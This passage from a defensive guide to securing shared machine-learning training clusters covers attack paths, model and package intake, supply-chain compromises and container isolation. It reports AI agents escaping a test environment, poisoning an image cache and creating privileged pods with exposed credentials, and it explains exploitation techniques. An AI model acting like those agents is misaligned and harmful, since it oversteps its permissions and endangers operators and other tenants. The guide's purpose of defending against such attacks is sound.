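- Notebooks, in which researchers write and run code, can hold passwords for other services and the addresses of servers that track experiments.
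- Cloud machines that run the training can hold secrets in their environment variables and a copy of the training code.
- Artifact storage holds the output of each training run, including the weights.
- The model registry, which is separate from the registry for container images, records the best models and so helps an attacker choose what to steal or alter.

In one of his scenarios, an attacker has used phishing to break into a company and has taken over a data scientist's workstation. The workstation holds credentials for Azure ML, Microsoft's cloud service for machine learning. With these, the attacker can open a notebook that contains the plain-text password for MLflow, a program that records experiments and stores models. The map therefore has edges from the workstation to the Azure ML account, from the account to the notebook, and from the notebook to MLflow. None of these steps requires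 a software flaw. Keeping the MLflow password out of the notebook would have removed the last edge.

Hawkins and his colleagues have carried out such attacks in tests for clients, so these edges exist in real companies, though he does not give the proportion that have them. A data scientist who turns against the company could carry out the same attacks without phishing, because they already have the same credentials.

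Earlier incidents show other edges. A Kubeflow notebook ran under a service account that could, by default, start containers in its own Kubernetes namespace, so an attacker who controlled the notebook could also run new containers there. In the second ShadowRay wave, attackers with access to Ray's job interface could reach every machine in the cluster.

An attacker with root on a machine can also act as anyone with an account there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a mining operation from May 2026 in which the attackers used root to switch to ordinary accounts without their passwords, because activity by root tends to raise alarms. Group-IB, which investigated the case, says the attackers had entered through a trusted connection from another network. A map that ends at the organisation's boundary would omit both that connection and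 a researcher's SSH key for another supercomputer.

### An example with 64 machines

Suppose four teams, A to D, share a cluster of 64 machines. Each team has 16 whole machines, so no two teams' jobs ever run on the same kernel. All 64 machines mount the same directory tree, or export, from one file server through NFS, a common protocol for using files over a network. The teams also share one image registry and one cluster API, which people use to start and manage jobs.

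The operator wants to protect ten assets. Eight of them are the checkpoint store and the set of token files that each of the four teams has. The other two are write access to the registry and administration of the cluster API.

This cluster has three weaknesses. It runs jobs in privileged containers, its file server accepts whatever user ID a machine presents, and team C's automation token can change any image in the registry and administer the API. The intrusion begins when a team A job loads a malicious dataset and an attacker takes control of the job.

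| What the attacker holds | What it gives | Assets reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| A job in team A | Team A's checkpoints and token files, which the job uses | 2 of 10 |
| The job's privileged container | Root on that job's machine | 2 of 10 |
| Root on the machine | The identity of any user on the file server, and with it the other three teams' checkpoints and token files | 8 of 10 |
| Team C's token | Write access to the registry and administration of the API | 10 of 10 |

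An attacker who takes over one of the 64 machines can reach every team's files. The teams' programs run on separate machines, but their files are all on a server that trusts every machine equally. The attacker can also use administrative access to the API to start jobs on the other 63 machines.

The result depends on where the attack starts, so the operator has to repeat the count for each kind of job. An attacker who compromises a job in team C immediately has the powerful token and can control the API without using the privileged container or the file server. The attacker can then access the other teams' files by starting jobs as those teams. An insider in team C already has the same access without compromising anything.

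An attacker can also reach some assets by more than one route. With write access to the registry, an attacker can alter an image that all four teams use. The next time a team starts a job from that image, the attacker's code runs with access to the team's files and tokens. This is slower than going through the file server, but fixing the file server alone would still leave every team's checkpoints exposed to anyone who holds team C's token.

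A count out of ten is easy to compare before and after a change, but it treats all assets as equally important. Administrative access to the API is worth more to most attackers than one team's checkpoints. The count also leaves out computing time, so it misses a criminal who mines cryptocurrency in team A's job and doesn't need to reach any other asset. An operator can add GPU hours to the list or count some assets more heavily. A state that wants team B's model weights needs only that team's checkpoint store, so the useful measure for this attacker is whether any route leads there.

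### Barriers that fail together

An edge is either on the map or absent, but real barriers fail only some of the time. Suppose an operator puts three barriers between a job and the rest of its machine: an ordinary user ID, a container without special privileges, and a packet filter on the machine that limits the job's network traffic. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each one.

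If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of three barriers, the chance of getting past all three is the product of the chances of passing each one given that the earlier ones have failed. If the barriers are independent, one failure makes the next no more likely, and the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If a single flaw opens all three, an attacker who gets past the first also gets past the others, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. The attacker is then 100 times more likely to succeed, even though each barrier on its own is as strong as before.

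Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can greatly increase an attacker's chance of getting through all three barriers. If one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a flaw common to all three, that flaw alone gives the attacker a 1 per cent chance. Adding the small chance that all three fail separately brings the total to about 1.1 per cent, roughly eleven times the figure for independent barriers.

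The machine's Linux kernel enforces all three barriers in this example, so one kernel flaw can open them all. Such flaws are plentiful. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an automated search that OpenAI ran in October 2026, which found 948 working ways to gain root from an ordinary account on a standard desktop version of Linux. By OpenAI's figures, each cost about $1,279. Some of these might fail inside a container, which blocks access to parts of the kernel, and OpenAI was reporting the bugs for repair. But attackers already have such flaws. Elastic Security Labs has analysed two, Copy Fail and DirtyFrag, that it describes as in the wild and as reliable paths to root.

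One attack can also compromise separate machines if they all run the same software. Hackaday also covers a flaw in how Linux sets up network connections, which an attacker could exploit without an account on the target. Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a working demonstration that gains root on servers using a particular network feature. If all 64 machines in the example used that feature and ran the same unpatched kernel, one technique could work on every one. Kernel developers had released a fix by mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Hackaday had not seen mass exploitation as of early November.

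Monitoring should also be independent of the machine it monitors. In the REF3364 intrusion, attackers with root access ran miners and altered a library to falsify the readings that should have exposed them. A power meter outside the machine would not have relied on that library. A hypervisor, or a network rule enforced by a separate device, can still confine a job after the container's kernel has failed to isolate it. But these barriers are not independent if the job can find an administrator's password that gives it control of both the kernel and the outer barrier, so an operator has to check who can reconfigure each barrier as well as which software runs it.

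The 10 per cent figures are invented, and an operator rarely has data for better ones. Such a percentage could also mean either the chance that one attempt succeeds or the chance that a usable flaw exists at all. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the uncertainty is about whether a flaw exists, repeating the same attack changes little, but trying many different attacks may find one that works, as the agent at Hugging Face did. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often someone will break in.

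The count of reachable assets has a different weakness, because it is complete only if someone has found every edge. If every edge on the map is real, the true blast radius is at least as large as the computed one, and a forgotten credential could make it much larger. Permissions also change each time a team adds a tool. The operator therefore has to draw the map from the permissions the cluster actually grants. A map based on intended roles would have missed the excess permissions of Hugging Face's shared connector.

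## Taking in third-party data, models and packages

On most training clusters, an attack can begin when a job opens a file from outside. Researchers need outside models and data, so the operator can't block these files, but can make sure that the first program to open one has no access to anything worth stealing. An intake procedure does this in five steps. The operator fetches the file, verifies that it is the expected one, converts it to a simpler format, inspects the result and admits it to an internal store, which is the only place training jobs read from.

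### Fetching and verifying

Fetching should only copy bytes to a disk, but common machine-learning tools combine it with loading. Transformers, a widely used Python library for running published models, downloads a model's files and builds the model from them in a single call. PyTorch Hub, part of the PyTorch training framework, downloads a repository of source code and runs the code that creates the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) found that PyTorch Hub does no security scanning or integrity checks. Hostile code may already have run by the time one of these combined calls finishes.

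An intake program should download the files to a quarantine directory without opening them. A dataset's configuration can list further files to fetch, and an address in that list may be a path on the local disk, as in the first flaw at Hugging Face, or may lead to an internal service such as the metadata service. The program should therefore accept only web addresses on approved hosts, and check the address again after every redirect.

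To pin a file, the operator records its exact version and its hash, or digest, then computes the hash of each copy received and refuses any that differs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for hostile code to reach someone who loads a model. An attacker can publish an altered copy of a good model, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or change the files on their way to the user or in a local cache. Pinning catches changes made in transit or in the cache, and it protects anyone who pinned a version published before the account was hijacked. It doesn't protect someone who pins the attacker's altered copy, because the recorded hash matches that copy. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so its value depends on what that person checked.

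### Model files that contain instructions

The conversion step has to open the file and deserialise it, which means turning it back into objects that a program can use. Some files can run code at that point. Python pickle files, for example, contain the instructions for rebuilding those objects.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how loading a pickle file can run code. Python has a small interpreter that reads the file's instructions in order, keeps intermediate results on a stack and returns the top one at the end. Most instructions rebuild ordinary values such as numbers and lists. But some import a function or class by name from the software on the machine, some call what the file has imported, and others alter existing objects, including those of the running program. A file can import a function that runs system commands and then call it, which gives the file's author control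 of the process as soon as someone loads the file. This needs no bug, because rebuilding a complicated model legitimately involves imports and calls.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3 per cent), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An operator who bans the format will therefore refuse some models that researchers want.

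PyTorch's own model files use pickle. The weights_only setting turns on a restricted loader, which reads the same instructions but accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values, and blocks other imports. The researcher has to separately supply the code that defines the model.

The restriction has failed at least twice. In April 2025, Ji'an Zhou showed that a model file could run commands even with the restriction on. In his advisory, reproduced in Kodem's *CVE-2025-32434*, he points out that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading as safe. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), and was fixed in version 2.6.0.

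A different flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some pickle instructions or the file's description of its stored arrays, so a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version and includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation as of 30 January. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of that Linux distribution as vulnerable, so administrators who install those packages do not get the fix.

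The restricted loader is still worth using because it stops the ordinary pickle attack, but such loaders also reject some clean models. Qin and colleagues report that another restricted loader, PickleBall, could not load 51 of 252 clean models in its developers' tests. Of those 51, 36 belonged to YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Some of these models use a function that is also useful to attackers, so permitting it would weaken the protection.

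### Repositories that ship their own code

A model can store its weights in a safe format and still depend on third-party code. New architectures often have components that the standard libraries lack, so their developers publish Python files that define them. The Transformers library runs these files if the user enables `trust_remote_code`. They run while the model is loading, with all the privileges of the user or job that loads it.

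Siddiq and colleagues searched five model hubs for repositories with a custom-code tag or with the file names that loading libraries expect, and found about 45,000. Hugging Face had 36,697 of these, or 1.74 per cent of its 2.1 million repositories. The researchers then traced which code could run during loading. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could, so a reviewer can set aside the rest, nearly half the total.

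They checked the reachable files with three tools that scan source code for weaknesses. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7 per cent of the repositories with custom code, CodeQL 5.2 per cent and Semgrep 4.6 per cent. Many of these findings have little to do with attacks. Most of Bandit's alerts were about assert statements, a common way to check assumptions in code, and 98 per cent of CodeQL's alerts came from a single rule about timing. Semgrep's results are more worrying, because unsafe deserialisation made up about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified. A fourth tool, YARA, looks for traces of known malware, but 83 per cent of its matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D graphics file format.

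The study therefore shows how much unreviewed code people run, but gives no clear evidence of how much of it is malicious. Its method can also miss code that a program assembles while running. On Hugging Face, Bandit produced 3,803 findings for code that unsafely downloads more files from the hub. Reviewing and pinning such a repository at intake does not cover the files it downloads later. On a worker without network access, the download fails and the reviewer learns of it.

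As of October 2025, none of the five hubs had comprehensive sandboxing for this code. Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that some people thought trust_remote_code only allowed metadata to load, while others confused it with pinning a revision. The discussions don't show how common these mistakes are, because people who post about a setting are likely to be having trouble with it.

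Conversion can't remove the need for custom code. If a standard library includes the model's design, the operator can use the library's version. Otherwise someone has to read the files that run during loading and copy a fixed revision of them into the organisation's own repository. The job that uses them should still have little access, because a reviewer can miss things.

### Settings that become code

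Configuration files can be unsafe to load, although they look safer than pickle because they are plain text. At Hugging Face, one setting pointed the loader to a local file, and another contained a template expression that the loader evaluated. A setting can also name the function that a program should call.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws of this last kind. They reviewed five machine-learning frameworks and five hubs, then studied the code of two tools advertised as safer ways to load complete models: the safe mode of Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both tools describe a model in JSON, a text format that holds only data, but each of the flaws in them let a model file run any code.

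The JSON text in a Keras model file lists the model's layers and names the Python class that builds each one. The loader looked up each name without checking that it belonged to a layer, so a file could name a function that starts other programs. Keras's developers then accepted names only from trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers next found an internal Keras function that switched safe mode off, so the developers added checks on the type of each named object. Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting, without a warning, when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team declined to fix this and said it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary, but the Keras team fixed it.

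Skops had users approve the types of object in a file before loading it. In two of the flaws, the approval step checked one field and the loader acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and the loader would load something else. The fixes made the loader require the fields to agree and show users more of what it would access.

The more a format can describe, the more its loader resembles an interpreter. An intake program can limit this by accepting only the type of value each field needs, such as a number, a name from a fixed list or a path inside the upload. It should reject a file with an unknown field rather than ignore the field, because a later program might use it.

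### A conversion worker with nothing to steal

Even careful loaders have flaws, so the operator should open each upload in a worker that handles only that upload. The worker can be a fresh micro-VM, as suggested for Hugging Face's conversions. The section on container images compares micro-VMs with other sandboxes. The worker receives a read-only copy of the quarantined file, a converter and one empty output directory. It has no credentials, shared file system or network access. Limits on memory, disk space and running time stop a small archive from expanding until it fills the machine. When the conversion ends or fails, the operator keeps the output and deletes the rest.

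For a PyTorch model, the converter reads the arrays and writes them to a safetensors file. The file has a header listing each array's name, data type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling code. For a dataset, the converter can write a plain table. If the upload refers to a local file, the reference can reach only the worker's own system files, which hold no secrets.

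When PyTorch's restricted loader rejects a model, the operator can try the ordinary pickle loader in the same kind of worker. Any hostile code in the model will run, but it can access only the upload and the converter. Researchers can therefore use older models without the operator having to trust those models.

A separate program outside the worker collects the output. It should accept one ordinary file with the expected name and a reasonable size, and it must refuse links, because a link could point to a file on the collector's own machine. Code in the worker could also write false weights, but an attacker gains little from this, because the uploader could have submitted those weights in the first place. If the operator reuses the worker, however, one hostile upload could alter the next publisher's model.

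The design has drawbacks. Someone must maintain a converter for every format, large models take up twice the space, and some models depend on objects that no data-only format can represent.

### Inspecting the result

The operator inspects the converted file because jobs will use that version. The operator can check, for example, that arrays have the shapes the model's design requires and that a table has the expected columns. Scanning the original file for signs of an attack may also expose a malicious publisher, even after conversion has removed the danger. The scanner also has to read hostile files, so it should run in a similar worker.

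Most pickle scanners check the functions a file imports against lists of permitted or forbidden ones. Qin and colleagues tested three such scanners on 706 clean files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 files it could read. Fickling flagged 99.6 per cent of the files it could read. ModelScan flagged only 4.2 per cent, but it could not finish scanning about 30 per cent of the whole test set. The 706 files were harder than average, because Hugging Face's own scan had given no valid result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

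Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when bad files are rare. Suppose an organisation downloads 10,000 files, of which five are malicious, and its scanner flags 1 per cent of clean files. The 9,995 clean files cause about 100 false alarms. If the scanner also catches all five malicious files, staff have 105 alerts to check, of which only one in 21 is real. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 17.5 hours, and staff who see so many false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

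If the scanner catches only four of the five malicious files, one remains among the 9,896 it passed. The chance that a file is malicious falls from 1 in 2,000 before scanning to about 1 in 10,000 among the files that passed. This is an improvement, but an attacker needs only one file to get through, and can test it against a public scanner before uploading it.

Scanners also miss files for reasons other than rarity. Qin and colleagues tried seven malicious files in packaging that a machine-learning framework could open, and none of the three scanners could scan any of them. ModelScan did scan two attacks the researchers designed, which hide the name of the function they call, but flagged neither.

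DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, avoids the packaging problem by using the framework's own loading steps. It simulates the dangerous instructions without running them, then uses a language model to judge whether the pattern looks like normal model loading. In a test on 959 clean and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and flagged 0.7 per cent of the clean ones. That rate would still cause about 70 false alarms in the example above. Zero misses in 92 files is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent. The designers chose the test files, and new kinds of attack could evade the scanner more often.

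Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading, with the company's permission, a demonstration of each of the six flaws they had found. They did this several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never gave the sixth a final label. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported. PickleScan relied on file names. It recognised a malicious pickle with one extension but reported the same file as "not a pickle" with another. The site also gave an "Unsafe" label to a harmless Keras model whose custom layer did nothing.

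Labels like these affect people's judgement. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. They showed participants short programs that loaded a shared model and asked them to rate their comfort with each from 1 to 10. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average rating from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number worried about hostile code from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights_only setting had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number worried from 28 to 13. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from hubs that scan their files.

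Some of that extra comfort was reasonable, because both settings do block known attacks. The survey also can't isolate the effect of the word "safe", because the PyTorch setting requires users to find the model's code elsewhere, which may have worried them. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contact. Still, few participants worried about hostile code in Keras's safe mode, even though the researchers had found several ways to run it there. An intake system would inform its users better with a label such as "no known attack found" or "format not supported".

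Conversion is therefore the better main control, with scanning as a supplement. If a scanner misses a malicious pickle, the attacker's code runs with the training job's access, whereas if a converter fails to handle the file safely, the code runs in a worker that has no access to anything else.

### What a safe format leaves open

Before admitting a converted file to the internal store, the operator should record its source, the hashes of the original and converted files, the converter's version and the person who approved it. Training jobs need only read access to the store. If a model later turns out to be malicious, the operator can use these records and the store's access logs to identify the jobs that used it.

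A data-only file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. PyTorch's 2026 flaw involved memory corruption, and a safetensors reader could in principle have a similar bug if it failed to check an array's size. Safetensors is a simpler format, though, so programmers have fewer things to check. Other formats fall between plain data and code. TensorFlow, for example, can store a model as a graph of operations. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that a model can misuse TensorFlow's functions to access files and the network while it runs. Converting weights to safetensors also doesn't protect against code in Python files elsewhere in the same repository.

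Converting a dataset or model to another format does not remove poisoned content. A dataset can include examples that teach a model to behave badly when it sees a certain phrase, and published weights can come from a model already trained this way. The harm is in the training examples or weight values, so the files still have a valid format and a matching hash. Detecting it requires checking where the data came from and testing the trained model.

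### Packages

Packages are programs, so an operator can't convert them to plain data. Installing one from source can run code, because the package can include a build script that the installer runs. A wheel, the ready-built form, needs no build script but can contain files that Python runs later.

An installer may also download a package from the wrong source. Suppose a company's machines get packages from both an internal server and the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages. An attacker who learns the name of an internal package can publish one with the same name and a higher version number on PyPI. An installer that gives the two sources equal priority will install the attacker's package.

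Attackers can also take over the real package. On 24 March 2026, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many providers of language models. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy. The malware collected credentials and sent them to an outside server. The Mozilla.ai post lists SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and database passwords among its targets.

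*Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the affected part of the package, but the malware in 1.82.8 did not need an import. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that 1.82.8 was a wheel with an extra file that ran every time Python started. A rule against build scripts would not have stopped it. On a training cluster, every Python job using a container image with 1.82.8 would have run the malware, even if the job never used LiteLLM.

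Pinning protected some users. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* quotes a maintainer's statement that people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because it used fixed package versions. Installing only releases that were at least a few days old would also have avoided the malicious versions, which PyPI blocked within hours. Willison (2026) considers such a delay probably the best current defence. It works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it also delays urgent repairs such as PyTorch's, so an operator needs a way to approve security fixes early.

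Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the published package differed from it. A reviewer has to inspect the package file itself, and even then might not see the same contents that an installer unpacks. PyPI found that uv, a popular installer, could unpack certain ZIP archives differently from other installers. PyPI now rejects such archives and has no evidence that anyone used them in an attack.

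A month later, on 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training runs. The malicious code ran whenever a program imported the library (NewMaxx, 2026, *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI*). Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a hijacked publisher account, but the maintainers wrote in their advisory, last updated on 12 May, that they were still looking for the cause. In that advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), they advise users to replace all exposed credentials, rebuild affected systems and return to version 2.6.1. However, PyPI had blocked the whole project, including 2.6.1, on the day of the attack.

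An internal mirror, a server that holds the organisation's approved packages, would have kept 2.6.1 available. It also prevents the confusion over names if image builds and jobs have no other source. The operator gives each project a list with the exact version and hash of every package, including dependencies. The hash matters because a publisher could add a new file to an old release without changing its version number. PyPI now rejects such additions once a release is 14 days old, but checking against a pinned hash detects them from the first day.

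The mirror should add a new release only after the waiting period and any review, and keep a record of which machines download it. If a release turns out to be malicious, administrators can use the record to identify which machines to investigate first. Datadog Security Labs advise assuming that every machine that installed a malicious LiteLLM version exposed all its credentials, and checking its network and Kubernetes activity as well as its packages. The mirror needs an internet connection, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a flaw in this kind of package service. Jobs should therefore be able to download approved files from the mirror but not make it fetch from an address they choose.

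## Building and running container images

A conversion worker and the training job that later reads its output normally start from a container image. An operator has to control both the image, which determines which programs run, and the container's settings, which determine how much of the node those programs can reach.

### What an image contains

An image consists of layers and a short configuration. Each layer is an archive of the files that one build step added or changed. The configuration lists the command to run and the environment variables, and usually includes a history of the build. When a container starts, the runtime stacks the layers so that they appear to the program as one ordinary directory tree.

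A later layer of a container image can hide a file but can't remove it from an earlier layer. If one build step copies in a password file and the next deletes it, the program in the container won't find the file, but anyone who downloads the image can read it from the earlier layer. A password passed as a build argument can also end up in the image's history. Current build tools can make a secret available to a single step without storing it in any layer. Once an image containing a secret has been shared, the operator has to replace the secret, because deleting the image doesn't delete the copies others have downloaded.

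Updating a node changes its kernel and its own programs but not the libraries in the images it runs. An image from early 2025 with PyTorch 2.5.1 still has that version's flaw in the restricted loader, even on a newly patched node. The operator needs an inventory of the packages in each image to find the affected images, and a schedule for rebuilding them.

Building an image also runs code, because most builds install packages. A build worker therefore needs much the same confinement as a conversion worker, with approved packages from the internal mirror and no lasting credentials. A separate service should upload the finished image, so a malicious package in the build can't write to the registry.

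### Tags, digests and signatures

People usually request an image by name and tag, such as "trainer:stable". A tag is a registry label that points to one version of the image, and anyone with write access to that part of the registry can normally point it at another version. According to OpenAI, during the July 2026 incident one agent used a customer's credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, to add a tag to an existing repository at an outside storage service.

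A digest always refers to the same image, because it is a hash of the image's manifest, a small file that lists the hashes of the configuration and every layer. Any change to a layer changes the digest. When a job requests an image by digest, the container runtime rejects anything that doesn't match. Pinning is practical even with very many images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a large language model was trained, reports that each of its office-work training tasks came as an image pinned by digest.

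A digest doesn't identify who made the image, so the build service can sign the digest with a private key, and the cluster can check the signature before it starts a container. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved exactly those bytes. The build service can also sign a provenance record, which names the source code, the build instructions and the service that ran them. An attacker who uses a stolen registry password to upload an altered image can't produce a matching record without also controlling the build.

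Neither a signature nor a build record proves that an image is safe. If the source code includes a malicious package, an uncompromised build still produces a valid signature and an accurate record of how the package got in. An old image with known flaws also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker who can move a tag can point it back to that version. Requiring both a signature and a specific digest prevents this substitution.

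### A cache that stored the wrong image

OpenAI's agents found a way to make a trusted image name point to a different image without touching the original registry. OpenAI kept local copies of outside images in Artifactory, the package service through which the agents had escaped. From 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in this cache, now listed as CVE-2026-66384. It sent a request that Artifactory interpreted one way to determine where to store an image and another way to determine where to fetch it from. As a result, Artifactory fetched the agent's own image and stored it under the name of a trusted image from the CyberGym benchmark.

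The agent was trying to get the target machine in its hacking test to start from this image, which would have let the agent run commands on that machine and complete the task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload pulled or ran the image.

The cache's check that an image belongs under the name it is stored with failed. A job that requested the CyberGym image by its correct digest would still have been safe, because the runtime would have detected the mismatch. But the digest has to come from the original build or directly from the publisher, because a poisoned cache would supply the digest of the attacker's image.

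Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists the affected Artifactory versions as those before 7.146.35 and those from 7.161.0 up to but not including 7.161.16. It rates the flaw's severity as moderate, at 5.3 out of 10. The score covers the effect on Artifactory itself but not on jobs that might later run the substituted image, so an operator who patches strictly by score could leave this flaw unpatched for too long.

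Each node also caches images. Docker's *CVE-2026-50195* describes a flaw in how containerd, a common container runtime, restored saved containers. A user with permission to create pods could make the node download a malicious image and label it with any tag. Another tenant's pod on that node would then run the image if the pod's settings allowed it to use a local copy, and the attacker's code would have that pod's identity. OSV's *CVE-2026-50195* (2026) dates the disclosure to 1 July and rates the flaw as medium severity. Versions 2.3.2, 2.2.5 and 2.1.9 contain the fix. Because Docker describes the attack as targeting tags, pinning images by digest should also protect the other tenant.

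### Root inside a container

Many images run their programs as root because installers expect it. The node's kernel also treats such a process as root (Kubernetes, 2026). Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, and the container runtime removes some of them. But if the process escapes through a kernel flaw or a carelessly configured mount, it is root on the node.

A user namespace maps user IDs inside a pod to different IDs on the node. If the node reserves 65,536 IDs for each pod, the first pod might get IDs 65,536 to 131,071 and the second 131,072 to 196,607. Root in the first pod is then user 65,536 on the node, and root in the second is user 131,072. Neither ID owns any of the node's files or matches an ID in the other pod. Any capabilities the pod receives apply only inside its namespace, so a program can administer its own network settings without gaining power over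 the node's.

Support for user namespaces became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36 in April 2026, ten years after it was first proposed, but each pod still has to opt in. Storage had been one obstacle because the node had to change the owner of every file in a volume before a pod with translated IDs could use it. The kernel can now translate file ownership when it mounts the volume, which takes the same time however many files the volume holds.

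Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that, with this translation, reads and writes to a mounted volume use the same IDs as they would without a user namespace, so root in the pod is still root for the files in its volumes. A user namespace therefore protects the node and its other pods from an escaped process, but doesn't protect shared data that the pod has mounted.

User namespaces also have restrictions that affect training clusters. A pod that mounts an NFS volume can't use a user namespace, because Linux's NFS client can't yet translate file ownership. The team behind Beam, for example, copied its training data to NFS servers in each cluster for production runs. A pod that uses the node's network, as some training jobs do to reach a fast interconnect, can't use a user namespace either. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes lifting the networking restriction.

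Other settings remove a container's default isolation. Privileged mode gives a container every capability and access to the node's devices, and turns off most of the usual kernel filters. The container's root user can then mount the node's disk and change any file on it. Mounting the node's directories into a container can be just as harmful, even without privileged mode. A read-only mount may expose other pods' tokens, and a mount that includes the container runtime's control socket lets a program start new containers with any settings.

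Host networking exposes less, but it lets a program reach services that are normally accessible only from the node itself, and network rules for pods may no longer apply to that program. Access to the node's process list can reveal what other tenants are running and, for a root process, the secrets in their environment variables. One pod that OpenAI's agents created in Hugging Face's clusters was privileged and had all three kinds of host access.

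### Container software for shared clusters

Docker normally relies on a daemon, a background service that runs as root and starts containers for users. Anyone allowed to send it requests can start a container that mounts the node's whole file system. Letting researchers use Docker on a shared node therefore amounts to making them administrators, so HPC centres generally offer alternatives.

Podman can run without a daemon or root. In this rootless mode, the container is an ordinary process that the user starts, and a user namespace maps root inside it to that user. Two small privileged helper programs assign the extra IDs that many images need. A shared file server may not recognise those IDs, so centres often have to keep Podman's images on local disks.

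Apptainer was designed for HPC. By default, a program in its containers keeps the user ID of the person who started it, so the file server applies the same permissions as it does to that person's other programs. Apptainer can mount an image with a setuid helper, a program that runs as root no matter who starts it. This is fast, but a flaw in the helper, or in the kernel code that reads the image file, could give a user root access. Without the helper, Apptainer uses a user namespace and reads the image through an unprivileged program. This can be slower, and the centre must let every user create user namespaces.

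The helper's one security advantage is that a centre can use it to restrict which images people run. Without it, users who can create user namespaces can install their own copy of Apptainer and ignore the restriction.

Charliecloud, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has no daemon or setuid helper. It has relatively little code to inspect, but it does little to isolate a container from the user's other programs. Apptainer also provides little isolation by default, and it mounts the user's home directory in the container. A malicious image can then read any SSH keys stored there without escaping the container, so a job that runs someone else's image should not mount the home directory.

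| Software | Privileged part on the node | Identity of root inside, seen from the node | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker with its usual daemon | The daemon | Root | Access to the daemon amounts to root |
| Rootless Podman | Two helpers that assign IDs | The user | Extra IDs can clash with shared storage |
| Apptainer with its setuid helper | The helper | The user, who normally stays non-root inside too | A flaw in the helper could give root |
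| Apptainer without it | None | The user | All users need access to user namespaces |
| Charliecloud | None | The user | Little separation from the user's own files and programs |
| Kubernetes pod with a user namespace | The kubelet and container runtime | An ID reserved for that pod | No NFS volumes or host networking |

User namespaces also carry a security risk, because they let ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that otherwise only root could use. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists a family of past kernel attacks that depended on this access. For a centre that patches promptly, removing a root daemon is usually worth the extra exposure.

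### Why GPU containers need privileged code

A container image can't include everything it needs to use a GPU, because part of NVIDIA's driver runs in the node's kernel and some of the libraries that programs call must match the driver's version. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit therefore adds the node's libraries and GPU devices to each container as it starts. This means that before the container's program begins, code with root privileges on the node works on a file system that the image's author designed.

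The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has had several security flaws. One of them, CVE-2024-0132, affected versions 1.16.1 and earlier in their default configuration. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, a crafted image could gain access to the node's file system by exploiting the delay between when the toolkit checked a resource and when it used it. The fix was incomplete, and TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* describes a way to bypass it, which became CVE-2025-23359.

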